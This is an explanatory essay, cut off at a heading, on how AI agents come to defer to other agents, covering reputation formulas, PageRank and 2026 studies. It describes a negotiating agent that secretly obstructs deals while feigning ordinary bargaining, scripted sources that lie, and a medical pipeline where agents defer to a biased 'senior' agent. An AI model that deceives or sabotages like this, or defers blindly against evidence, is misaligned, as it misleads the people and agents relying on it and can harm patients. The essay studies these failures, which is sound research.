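# How AI agents come to be trusted and followed by other AI systems

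## What does it mean for one AI agent to be an authority for others?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Agents increasingly work alongside other agents, and much of what an agent reads was written by another agent, including bug reports, summaries, recommendations and instructions. When many agents act on one agent's output without checking it, that agent has become an authority for them, whether or not anyone intended it.

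Suppose one agent maintains a list of software packages that work together. It has run for months under the same name and updates the list every night. Fifty other agents, each building a program for its own user, open the list when they need a package and install the version listed there without testing it first.

Both the maintainer and the fifty installers are agents in the textbook sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt. It divides an agentic language model into the model itself and a harness, the code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) adds the environment and the person or institution that delegates the work. These additions matter for authority because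 all fifty-one agents could run the same model and still be in very different positions, since only one of them has the list.

The maintainer is also a persistent agent, meaning that it keeps an identity, memory or working files across many interactions, so others can return to it. The fifty show deference, which means acting on another system's output without checking it fully, including when their own evidence contradicts it. An installer that has just watched version 2.1 crash, and installs 2.1 anyway because it is on the list, defers in the fullest sense. Uptake is the use of an agent's output in another system's decision or action. Installing from the list counts as uptake, but opening the list or posting a thank-you under it does not. Reliability is how often a source is right on a given kind of question. The list might be right about 98 packages in 100 on Linux and 60 in 100 on Windows,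 and a single average would hide this difference from agents installing on Windows, which most need to know it.

These definitions don't require that the fifty be wise to defer. Philosophers usually count someone as an authority only if there is good reason to defer to them. A footnote in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), a paper on military agents, defines an epistemic authority as someone whose beliefs one has good reason to defer to because that person is more reliable or more expert. For AI agents, it seems better to separate being followed from deserving to be followed, because which sources agents follow is a question about behaviour that one can answer without knowing whether those sources deserve it.

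### Belief and obedience, appointment and emergence

The maintainer of the list has informational authority, which means that others accept its claims as true, but it gives no orders. An agent has directive authority when others carry out its instructions. Either kind can exist without the other. Every agent in a company might believe a monitoring agent's outage reports, even though the monitoring agent has no power to make anyone restart a server. Workers might also carry out a manager agent's plan despite having good evidence against the claims it rests on.

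Authority can also be either assigned, meaning that a designer, a prompt or a permission confers it, or emergent, meaning that it arises from interaction. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of authority, each with a plausible example.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests assigned informational authority in a medical experiment. Five agents handle a case one after another, and the third makes a biased recommendation. In some runs, the prompts of the fourth and fifth agents mention the third agent's experience. The clinical inputs, the roles and the biased recommendation are the same in every run. No prompt tells an agent to follow an authority, and the prompts that mention the third agent's experience also warn that authorities may be wrong. The experiment looks for authority deference bias, in which a designated authority sways the decision more than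 its evidence justifies. In the paper's notation, the evidence alone gives each possible action *a* a probability P(*a* | *e*), and the bias is an extra weight on the action the designated authority recommended.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) isolates assigned directive authority by comparing two versions of a team. In one, a manager agent can reject a worker's output and require the worker to revise it, up to two times per run. In the other, the same agent is a peer that passes work forward and can only comment. Roles, prompts, tools, models and data are the same in both versions.

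The package list is an example of emergent informational authority if nobody told the fifty to use it. If a developer had written the list's address into their instructions, the same installations would reflect assigned authority, and an observer who saw only the installations could not tell the difference. Directive authority can also emerge, as when one agent in a group of equals starts posting a division of labour, the others take the tasks it gives them, and by the end of the day it is the group's coordinator, an agent that assigns work to other agents. Coordinators emerged this way among OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

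Permissions complicate the idea of assigned authority. *AuthorityLens* (2026) is a framework for measuring what an agent system may do, how many participants must act together to do it, and how much power each participant holds. Applied to coding tools, it showed that the names of settings are a poor guide to these properties. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the "Full Access" setting barely widened what the system could do, but it heavily concentrated that power in the assistant carrying out the task. When an agent creates helpers, each helper can also hold the same power, with no added requirement that two of them agree before using it. However, the framework covers only power over files, accounts and commands. An agent with the right to delete a database may have no influence on what other agents believe, and the package maintainer can shape fifty programs without any special permission.

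### What persistence might contribute

An agent may come to be trusted because it stays around. This could happen in at least four ways, all of which are hypotheses.

The first is a stable name, which lets other agents connect today's message with last month's. *Synergy* (2026), which describes an agent built for open networks, argues that agents need identity to build reputations and to delegate based on track records rather than self-descriptions. That passage argues for a design and does not measure deference. A stable name is also not enough to identify a single agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines a persistent agent as a combination of identity, private memory and versioned code that can move between models, harnesses and servers. The paper points out that if the agent's directory is copied to two servers, both copies carry the same identifier.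 To know which one is the continuation, other agents need a traceable lineage and a rule about which copy has the right to act.

A name is also hard to rely on because an agent can keep it while its model changes. Zhao and Zhao moved an established agent from one model and harness to another, and its identity, memory and task records survived. They say explicitly that this mechanical continuity does not show that the agent behaves the same afterwards. If the package maintainer changed its model overnight, it would keep its name and its months of good entries, but a new model would judge whether packages work, so the old entries might be poor evidence about the next one. Asking the agent who it is is not enough to test for this. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) proposes a benchmark that checks whether a deployed agent acts on, protects and correctly updates a written identity, as well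 as whether it can recite it.

A second possible contribution is the record itself. If past entries in the list carry dates and results, an installer could estimate the maintainer's reliability before deferring. A reputation system would make this estimate for the installer by turning records or ratings of past conduct into a score that others can consult. But a record of two hundred nightly updates shows only that the maintainer was active, not that its entries were correct.

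The third candidate is accumulated files. Other agents may rely on one that has spent months collecting error logs and fixes simply because a newcomer could not quickly reproduce them. The kind of thing that has persisted matters, and Zhu and Cai warn against treating conversation context, memory of past episodes, a resumable task record, a learned skill and a lasting permission as interchangeable. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that an agent acting on a memory must also consider where the memory came from, since a first-hand observation deserves different treatment from a claim passed on by an untrusted agent. If the maintainer copied half its entries from agents it didn't know and can no longer tell which half, others have less reason to rely on its memory.

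Finally, agents may defer to a source simply because it is available. An agent can get an answer from the maintainer at three in the morning, but not from the more careful agent that ran last Tuesday. If availability drives deference, we would expect agents to defer to an available source even when a more reliable one takes longer to reach.

An experimenter could separate these hypotheses because they make different predictions. The experimenter could first give the same list to a new agent with a new name. If installations continue as before, the fifty were relying on the file and not on the maintainer. Keeping the name but deleting the history, or keeping both but making the agent slow to respond, would test the other explanations in turn.

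Persistence does not automatically lead other agents to defer to an agent. The AI Village, run by the research initiative AI Digest, is a long-running environment in which agents have memory files, their own virtual computers and shared documents. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed it as an outside observer when it had grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day. The agents wrote onboarding guides but did not point new agents to them, and they wrote down lessons that they later had to rediscover. Even after they gained the ability to search the Village's history, they left it largely unused. This is field observation rather than a controlled experiment, and agents elsewhere may behave differently, but it shows that agents can have names, files and availability and still often not use what others have recorded.

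### Counting attention

The easiest way for an outsider to find out which agents are authorities is to count the replies, links or citations each agent receives. These counts also show attention concentration, the degree to which replies, links or citations go to a small share of agents.

A refinement weights each link by the standing of the node it comes from. Kleinberg (1999), in *Hubs, Authorities, and Communities*, explains the idea with scientific journals: of two obscure journals with equal citation counts, the one that *Science* and *Nature* cite often probably deserves the higher rank. PageRank, the method on which Sergey Brin and Larry Page based Google's search engine, applies this to web pages, and it works equally well on a network of agents. For a node *v* in a network of *N* nodes,

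$$PR(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{u \to v} \frac{PR(u)}{L(u)}$$

where the sum runs over every node *u* that links to *v*, *L*(*u*) is the number of links going out from *u*, and *d* is a constant, usually 0.85. Each node starts with a small fixed amount, (1 − *d*)/*N*, and then receives a share of the score of every node that links to it.

Take three agents, A, B and C. A links to C, B links to C, and C links to A. Nobody links to B, so B has only the fixed amount, 0.15/3 = 0.05. The other two depend on each other:

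- PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)
- PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × (PR(A) + 0.05)

Solving the pair of equations gives about 0.464 for A and 0.486 for C. Of C's two incoming links, the one from A contributes about 0.394 to its score and the one from B only about 0.043. A has a single incoming link but scores almost as high as C, because that link comes from C, the best-connected node in the network.

The phrase "authoritative source" also has an older technical meaning in web search. Kleinberg's *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment* treats whoever links to a page as conferring some authority on it. It calls the best sources on a topic authorities, and pages that link to many of them hubs. Because the quality of a hub and the quality of an authority depend on each other, the algorithm calculates both by repetition. It sets each page's authority weight to the sum of the hub weights of the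 pages linking to it, sets each page's hub weight to the sum of the authority weights of the pages it links to, rescales both, and repeats until the weights settle.

All of these methods treat a link as a small vote, but links are often not endorsements. Kleinberg recognized from the start that people also create links for navigation and paid advertising. For the query "java", the pages with the most incoming links included two good answers alongside advertisements for Caribbean holidays and the home page of Amazon Books. Among agents, a reply might be a greeting or an objection. If thirty agents comment under the package list to report that it broke their programs, the maintainer's score goes up. PageRank does not fix this, because it weighs who is linking and ignores what they wrote. Conversely, if the fifty install without ever commenting, the maintainer has no incoming links and receives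 the lowest score the formula allows.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks agents on Moltbook, a social network of AI agents, using PageRank (*d* = 0.85), with a link from each agent to every agent whose post or comment it had answered. An agent named Dominus ranked third with 681 incoming links, while SelfOrigin ranked seventh with 752. PageRank can produce this order because it gives more weight to links from highly ranked agents. Li and colleagues conclude that the leading agents derive authority from their usefulness to others. That may be true, but the network consists of comments and replies, with no record of whether any agent believed a claim or carried out a recommendation. The ranking therefore measures attention, which is easily mistaken for authority.

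### Testing for uptake

A stricter test is to change the source's output and see whether others' actions change. Suppose versions 2.0 and 2.1 of a package work equally well, and an experimenter changes the package list from 2.1 to 2.0 and leaves everything else alone. If forty of the fifty agents now install 2.0, the list has uptake, even if it has drawn few replies. To detect deference, the experimenter would instead list a version that fails, with a fault that a short test would expose. Agents that defer will install it instead of checking and rejecting it.

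*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a more elaborate form of this test on models that exchange messages while choosing between two options over several rounds. The experimenters replay a decision with the same history and change only the current message. They delete it, replace it with a fixed dummy text, or show the receiving model its own words under the partner's name. In another condition, they present the partner's words as the receiving model's own.

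That reversal matters for the study of authority. If changing a message changes the recipient's action, the recipient is using the message, but perhaps only because it contains a good argument that would have worked from anybody. Showing that the source also has an influence requires keeping the words the same and changing the apparent author. The medical experiment similarly kept the recommendation the same and changed what the later agents read about the agent behind it.

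Outside a laboratory, researchers can rarely edit an agent's output. They can instead wait for it to make a mistake, reverse itself or go offline, and see whether other agents change what they do. This evidence is weaker, because the other agents may be responding to something else that changed at the same time. If the maintainer drops a package from the list on the day the package stops working, fifty agents may abandon it that afternoon without having looked at the list.

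## When should an agent defer to a source, and can agents learn this from experience?

An agent should defer to a source when the source is more likely to be right than the agent is, and when checking would take more effort than it is worth. One can calculate both for simple questions.

Suppose an installer wants to know whether version 2.1 of a package works on its system. The answer is yes or no, and before hearing from anyone the installer has no reason to favour either, so the prior odds are even. Several sources then give it their answers. If a source is right with probability *p*, it is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to answer "yes" when the true answer is yes as when it is no. As long as the sources make their mistakes independently of one another, these ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each source therefore gets the weight

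$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the installer adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the larger total. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that this rule is optimal when the sources are independent and the voter knows how reliable each one is. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) calls it the log-odds rule.

With natural logarithms, a source that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85, and one that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20. Two 70% sources cannot outvote the 90% source, but three narrowly can. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero. One that is right less than half the time has a negative weight, because the installer can still learn from it by believing the opposite of what it reports.

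Now suppose the installer has its own evidence, perhaps from an error log, that is right 70% of the time. The maintainer of the package list is right 90% of the time, and the two disagree. The probability that the maintainer is right and the installer is wrong is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Exactly one of them must be right, so the maintainer is right with probability 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. The installer should defer, but with less than 90% confidence, because its own evidence counts against the maintainer.

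The agent should check before installing if the check prevents more expected loss than it causes. If an error means a loss of 100, following the maintainer carries an expected loss of about 21. A conclusive check removes that loss, so it is worthwhile if checking itself causes a loss below about 21. If the two had agreed, both would be wrong with probability 0.03/0.66, and a check would be worth less than 5.

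An inconclusive check is less useful and may not help the installer decide at all. Suppose the only available test is right 60% of the time. Even if the result supports the installer, the odds in the maintainer's favour fall only from 3.9 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1. The installer will follow the maintainer whatever the result, so it shouldn't spend any resources on the test, even though the result would make its beliefs more accurate.

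### Copies and shared mistakes

A second package list now agrees with the maintainer, and it too has been right 90% of the time. If its author tested the package separately, the odds that the maintainer is right rise to about 35 to 1, a probability of 97%. But if the author copied the maintainer's entry, the second list would show the same answer whether the entry was right or wrong. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the probability that the maintainer is right stays at 79%. An installer that treated the copy as independent evidence would value a further check at only about 3, when it is worth 21.

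Sources can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that ran the same model and started at the same time to build a game. Eighteen of them gave their branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, the same name. A shared name is harmless, but if agents running one model also tend to share errors, agreement among fifty of them may be little stronger evidence than one agent's answer.

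### Estimating reliability from a record

The log-odds rule assumes that the installer already knows how reliable each source is. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* notes that the 1982 result does not settle what to do when each source's reliability is only estimated from experience.

A common estimate comes from the beta reputation system, a classical method that Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, adapt to language models. In its basic form, it treats every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before there is any evidence. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the expected reliability is

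$$\hat{p} = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

Eighteen successes and two failures give a beta estimate of 19/22, or 0.86, slightly below the raw success rate of 0.90. With 180 successes and 20 failures, the estimate is 0.896, because the starting assumption matters less as the record grows. The correction matters most for new sources. A source with one success and no failures has a raw success rate of 100%, which would give it infinite weight under the log-odds rule, so one lucky answer would let it outvote all the other sources. Its beta estimate is 0.67.

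If 0.86 is the installer's best estimate for the maintainer, there is a 73% chance that the maintainer is right in the disagreement, and a conclusive check is worth up to 27. Sarker and colleagues also discount old evidence by multiplying past counts by 0.9 after each round, so an observation keeps about a third of its weight after ten rounds. This would help the installer if the maintainer changed its model.

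Someone also has to establish which answers were right. A crash is obvious, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for a year. In *Towards Group Learning*, each judge estimates an expert's competence from how often the judge expects to agree with that expert. This method needs no answer key, but it overrates experts who share the judge's mistakes. Agents could also pool their counts into a shared reputation score, though they would then have to trust whoever reported them.

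Some ways of using a source produce no record of its reliability. In a scheduling task from *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), an agent can either delegate a job to a partner and see whether it succeeds, or pay for a backup that guarantees the job gets done. The backup is safer, but an agent that uses it learns nothing about the partner.

Even a long record on one task may not predict performance on another. Partway through the same scheduling task, a software change alters the partner's performance in one domain, and its results in another domain are no evidence of how it will now perform in the changed one. Similarly, Feng, Yang and Poria (2026) argue in *Σ-Mem* that a language model that is reliable at mathematics may fail at looking up facts. Chu and Huang add that a partner's success with help is weak evidence of what it can do alone.

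The package list is correct for 98 packages in 100 on Linux and 60 in 100 on Windows, so its weight is 3.9 on Linux and 0.4 on Windows. An installer on Windows that used the Linux record would give the list almost ten times the weight it deserves. It should instead follow its own 70% evidence, which has about twice the list's weight on Windows.

### Can models work out that a source is lying?

Anthropic tested this on its own Claude models. In each episode, a listener agent made ten to fifteen scored decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe directly. All its information came from four scouts, which were scripts rather than models. Each scout reported on part of the world, such as a route's speed, and the parts overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. Nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable,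 but the overlap meant that a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

Anthropic compared the listeners with two baselines. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even contradictory ones. "Learn who lies" ignores the liar's reports once contradictions with two other scouts expose it. The gap between the baselines is how much a listener can gain by working out whom to believe. Newer models achieved more of that gain, and the models ranked in the same order across four scenarios. In the route decisions, accuracy fell as the bad scout lied more often. Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models fell to 0.62.

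A listener could score low because it misses the contradictions or because it notices them and goes on averaging anyway. Anthropic leans towards the second explanation. It concludes that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have incentives and that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but that the models were not disposed to act on this without prompting. The route scores alone fit either explanation. The episodes were also short. A scout that lies a fifth of the time tells only about three lies in fifteen reports, so even a listener that caught every lie could benefit on only a few decisions.

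In Anthropic's group tasks, reaching the right answer depended on the other members believing the one member who held a decisive fact, so making the models more suspicious of everyone wouldn't be a good fix.

### Naming the reliable peer and following it

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether models recognise a reliable source and whether they use that knowledge. In their task, a model sees a record of earlier rounds in which several peers answered questions. The record has no answer key, so the model must work out for itself who was right. It then gets a new question along with the peers' answers.

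They first trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning to give correct final answers to mathematics and coding problems. Each model had two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, and a record of five rounds. At test time, they swapped the peers' roles for the final question. A model that relied on the record should then follow the peer that was now wrong and lose accuracy.

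When the models could read the peers' reasoning, the swap barely mattered, with changes ranging from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 2.7. The models judged the arguments and made little use of the record. They still relied heavily on their peers. When both peers gave wrong answers, accuracy fell from around 85% to between 20% and 49%, and to below 15% when the models saw only the peers' answers.

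Epistemic Context Learning, the method the paper is named after, makes a model consider its peers' record first. The model first sees only the record and writes a profile of its peers. It then sees the profile, the new question and the new answers, but not the record. In one version, the model must also name its most trustworthy peer, and the small models are rewarded during training for naming the right one.

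The table gives results for this version with four peers and five past rounds. One peer always gave the right answer and the other three gave plausible wrong ones, without showing their reasoning. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions. An agent that guessed would pick the reliable peer 25% of the time.

| Model | Named the reliable peer, MMLU-Pro | Named the reliable peer, GPQA | Final answer right, MMLU-Pro | Final answer right after the swap, MMLU-Pro |
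|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 96.7% | 52.5% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 86.7% | 40.0% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 85.0% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 90.0% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 92.5% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, all five models were good at finding the reliable peer. On GPQA, the two small Qwen models did much worse, probably because they could not tell which of the past answers were correct. Model size only roughly predicted performance, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen beat the 8-billion-parameter one on both tests. The test sets are small, with 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, so a single GPQA question changes the score by 2.5 percentage points.

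The reliable peer was always right, so a model that followed it every time it identified it would answer correctly at least as often as it identified that peer. Gemini 3 Flash met this standard on MMLU-Pro. GPT-5-mini identified the reliable peer in 98.9% of cases but answered correctly in only 87.8%. On GPQA, it identified the reliable peer for 36 of the 40 questions but got five of those 36 wrong.

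After the swap, Gemini 3 Flash lost 31 points and GPT-5-mini lost 9. Following a peer that has answered five out of five questions correctly is sensible, so the larger loss isn't a flaw. A model that relies on a good source gains more while the source is right and loses more when it goes wrong.

It is less clear how much an agent should rely on such a record. Gemini 3 Flash answered 90.0% of GPQA questions correctly without peers, but only 35.0% when all four peers gave wrong answers. Five successes and no failures give a beta estimate of 6/7, or 0.86, which is below 0.90. On that estimate, Gemini 3 Flash should have kept its own answer when it disagreed with the trusted peer. But deferring had worked well in the normal condition, where it scored 97.5%. A model that assumes each source is either excellent or useless could reasonably infer a higher accuracy than 0.86 from five right answers.

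Zhou and colleagues found that it helps to have the model answer the question independently and then feed that answer into the final stage. When all peers were wrong, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy to 55.0%, still far below the 90% it achieves alone. Its accuracy did not drop in the normal condition, where it reached 100%.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a more natural version in which four different models answered as well as they could, with Gemini 3 Flash as the strongest peer. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro gained little from this peer. The researchers guess that this is because both models share its knowledge and ways of reasoning, so its answers would be close to copies of their own.

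### Keeping the record outside the model

Σ-Mem, the method of Feng and colleagues, stores a source's record as numbers outside the language model and takes account of the kind of question. It turns each question *x* into a vector φ(*x*) of length 1 that represents the skill it calls for. Every peer *p* has a matrix *M<sub>p</sub>* that starts at zero. Once the system learns whether the peer was right, it updates the matrix:

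$$M_p \leftarrow \gamma M_p + \eta\, c\, \phi(x)\phi(x)^{\top}$$

Here *c* is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, η sets the size of each update, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes old evidence fade. When a new question *x* arrives, the peer's score is φ(*x*)<sup>⊤</sup>*M<sub>p</sub>*φ(*x*). Expanding this over the past questions *x<sub>k</sub>* gives

$$s_p(x) = \eta \sum_k \gamma^{a_k} c_k \left(\phi(x_k)\cdot\phi(x)\right)^2$$

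where *a<sub>k</sub>* is the number of updates since question *k*. The squared term is 1 when an old question points in the same direction as the new one and 0 when the two are unrelated. If the vectors separated Linux questions from Windows questions, successes on Linux would add almost nothing to the package list's score on Windows.

A second matrix records which peers tend to be right or wrong together, which affects how much weight their agreement deserves. The central model then judges each peer's answer while the memory shifts the model's activations according to that peer's record.

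Feng and colleagues used three small peers with different strengths: mathematics, answering questions from retrieved documents, and coding. Five Qwen models each served as the central model, which chose which peer's answer to use. The hardest test changed which peer was reliable. The smallest central model, Qwen3-0.6B, chose the same peer for more than 1,800 of 2,685 questions however far reliability shifted. Its accuracy fell from 61.0% with no shift to 46.2% at the strongest shift. With Σ-Mem, its accuracy at the strongest shift was 71.1%.

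The method did worse when half the past evidence supported the old favourite and half supported the new one. Accuracy fell for four of the five central models, for example from 68.9% to 66.0% for Qwen3.5-9B. Feng and colleagues argue that the mechanism did not fail, because a memory that faithfully records ambiguous evidence will itself be ambiguous. That defence seems too generous. Under the log-odds rule, a source with an evenly split record gets a weight of zero, so the decision depends on other evidence. With Σ-Mem, Qwen3.5-9B instead chose one peer for 1,910 of the 2,685 questions, up from 1,013 without it.

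On six benchmarks from outside the training domains, Σ-Mem improved results for 27 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Feng and colleagues also used the memory alone to pick a peer before any peer had answered. The chosen peer was right about 60.7% of the time, against 59.1% for a majority vote among the peers and 57.5% for always using the best single peer. Picking the best peer for each subtest with hindsight would have given 60.8%, so a record of this kind could hardly have done better. But the gain over a majority vote is small and depends on feedback. Accuracy rose steadily as the experimenters revealed the outcomes of more questions, from 5% of them to 100%.

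### Acting on trust in a negotiation

Sarker and colleagues tested whether agents act on trust when they have goals of their own. Five agents represent parties such as a company, a ministry and a local community, and negotiate a deal on five issues with four options each. Each party has private preferences and a minimum it will accept. A deal needs four of the five votes, and the game ends if none passes within fifteen rounds. One of the five agents secretly wants no deal and disguises its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. In every game, at least one possible deal would satisfy the four honest parties, who could pass it without the saboteur's vote.

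The same parties play twenty games in a row, and only trust scores carry over between games. After each game, every agent scores the others in one of three ways. It can report good and bad behaviour, which the beta formula turns into a score, fill in a rubric of five measures, or use its own criteria. Some agents receive only the scores and a short definition. Others also receive instructions on how to use the scores when they propose and vote.

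The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, in settings with either one or two hard bargainers among the honest parties. The agents usually identified the saboteur. With two hard bargainers, they gave it the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. Only the beta formula stayed above 89% in every condition in that setting, although it was not the best method for either model.

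Trust scores alone did not significantly increase agreement in any condition. With one hard bargainer, agents running Grok reached a deal in 45.5% of games without scores, 35.5% to 45.0% with scores alone, and 58.0% to 68.5% with both scores and instructions.

Better trust scores do not explain this gain. Agreement still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points when the experimenters gave agents with instructions the scores that agents had formed without them. Instructions without useful scores were not enough. When every score was fixed at 0.5 or drawn at random, agreement did not differ significantly from the condition without trust.

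Sarker and colleagues call the unused value the trust-agreement gap. For a given model and a given set of trust scores, let α(*I*) be the probability of agreement under instruction *I*. The gap is

$$\Delta = \sup_{I'} \alpha(I') - \alpha(I)$$

or the difference between the best result that any instruction could produce and the actual one. Nobody can try every instruction, but any instruction that does better shows that the gap is at least that large. For Grok with one hard bargainer, better use of the same scores would have avoided at least 30% to 47% of the failed negotiations. With two hard bargainers the measured improvement was only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be chance.

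The agents acted on distrust more reliably than on trust. They accepted the saboteur's proposals in only 15% to 28% of votes, but they also accepted only about half of the proposals that met their own minimum and came from someone they trusted. Some held out for a better offer. Others drew a bad conclusion from a correct belief. For example, one agent was certain that a distrusted party would reject the deal and concluded that the deal would fail however it voted itself, although the deal could pass without that party.

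Gemini formed more accurate trust than the other model but benefited less. Adding instructions changed its agreement rate by at most 4 points in either direction. It may already have used its scores as well as it could, or it may have needed different instructions.

### Paying for the right checks

Chu and Huang built 324 scenarios simple enough to solve exactly, because in a negotiation it is hard to say what the best choice would have been. In each scenario, a model makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate work, check it or help the partner improve. The prompt describes how the partner behaves and lists all the costs, so for each decision they could calculate the action with the lowest expected cost over the rest of the scenario.

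The middle column of this table shows how often each model made all three decisions optimally. The last column covers 15 scenarios in which the best opening move gives a slightly worse result at first but lets the agent learn something useful about its partner.

| Model | All three decisions optimal | Chose the better long-term opening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 12 of 15 |
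| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 12 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 1 of 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 3 of 15 |

GPT-5.6 Sol decided almost perfectly how much to rely on a partner when the rules were explicit. The other models often responded to evidence in the right direction but went too far. Chu and Huang gave each model 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence or in how the partner behaved. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its decision in exactly the pairs where it should have, but both of its decisions were optimal in only 86.1% of pairs. In one pair, the cheapest choice was a basic contract after the partner had succeeded and a performance contract after it had failed. Sonnet bought the performance contract after the success and an even more expensive guarantee after the failure.

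Models also bought too many checks. In 32 scenarios the best decision was not to check, but Sonnet paid for a check in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. Of the 108 needless checks the seven models bought, 61 were like the 60% test in the package example and could not have improved any later decision. In another case, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046.

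Haiku also made the opposite error, skipping 8 of the 42 checks that were worth buying. More often, models overlooked what they could learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, an agent could reserve the routes suggested by two advisers or rely on just one. Sonnet and Haiku reserved both, which had a slightly lower immediate cost (1.837 against 1.860) but would reveal only that at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser would have shown whether that adviser was any good and lowered the expected cost over all three stages from 9.282 to 8.681.

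In seven matched pairs of workflows, Sonnet bought the useful information every time it was labelled as an audit, but never when it came from how the agent divided the work. Its difficulty therefore wasn't a general reluctance to pay for information. Counting how often an agent checks its sources would be a poor measure of whether it trusts them appropriately.

Chu and Huang tested whether the models made mistakes because they misjudged how reliable their partners were. In 24 scenarios, they supplied the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence, but GPT-6 Luna and Haiku gained little. Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Most decisions had already been right, which limited the room for improvement.

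Learning who is reliable therefore seems easier than deciding whom to follow and when to pay for a check, at least when there is a clear record and the model can tell which past answers were right. GPT-5-mini made too little use of a peer it had correctly identified as reliable, while Gemini 3 Flash followed its peers into errors it would have avoided alone. Clear instructions partly closed the gap between what Grok knew and what it did in negotiations, and a formula can make the decision when the costs and probabilities are known. An agent that meets a stranger on an open network usually has neither clear instructions nor known costs and probabilities, and may have little to go on beyond labels and apparent status.

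## Which signals make a language model accept another agent's word?

A language model may accept another agent's claim because of a job title, a remark about experience, a place in a hierarchy or a familiar name, without knowing how often that source has been right. Such signals can be useful. If agents with the title "expert" are right 80% of the time and other agents 60%, the log-odds rule gives an expert a weight of 1.39 and anyone else 0.41. But the title justifies the extra weight only if the agents that have it are more accurate, and whoever writes an agent's prompt can usually add the title without evidence of accuracy. A model that gives the title more weight than it deserves shows authority bias.

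### A remark about experience

The medical experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* shows how much a short description can change. The first of its five agents adds risk scores to a patient's record. The second applies clinical guidelines and recommends plan A, which the experiment treats as correct. The third, prompted to act as a senior clinician who favours common diagnoses and discounts "paper data", recommends plan B. The fourth checks for allergies, contraindications and dosing errors, and the fifth issues the final plan.

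One case involves a 58-year-old man with severe pneumonia. Guidelines call for a combination of drugs, but the third agent recommends ciprofloxacin alone. When the later prompts did not mention the third agent's experience, the fifth agent objected that a single drug might not cover all the likely bacteria and cited a local resistance rate of 15% for that class of antibiotic.

When the prompts described the third agent as highly experienced, the fifth agent recommended ciprofloxacin alone and rated its confidence "very high". It acknowledged the guidelines but appealed to "my clinical gestalt" and "my experience". Its job was to summarize, and it had no clinical experience. It seems to have adopted the senior clinician's point of view along with the recommendation.

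The final plan was B in all ten runs with the remark about experience and in none of the ten runs without it.

Ten runs per condition are enough to show that the remark made a difference in this set-up. If it had made none, the chance of all ten errors falling in the ten runs with the remark would be about 1 in 185,000. The paper also claims that the failure is deterministic, but ten runs are too few to show that, because a true error rate of 74% would still produce ten errors in ten runs about 5% of the time. The paper calls the runs independent cases but describes the clinical inputs as identical. If every run used the same patient, the result shows how consistently the agents handled that patient, but little about how they would handle others.

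Even a remark that carried little weight could have caused a complete reversal. Suppose the evidence makes plan A 80% likely to be right and plan B 20%. An agent that multiplies B's probability by some factor for the author's experience will switch to B once the factor exceeds 4. If the evidence favours A by only 55% to 45%, any factor above 1.22 is enough. The experiment recorded only which plan won, so the factor could have been anywhere above the threshold.

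The runs also don't show which agent the remark swayed, because the fourth and fifth agents both read it and both switched to plan B every time. The fifth may have deferred to the senior clinician or to the fourth agent, which was supposed to be an independent check. Giving the remark to only one of the two agents at a time would help distinguish these explanations.

### What a title changes in a debate

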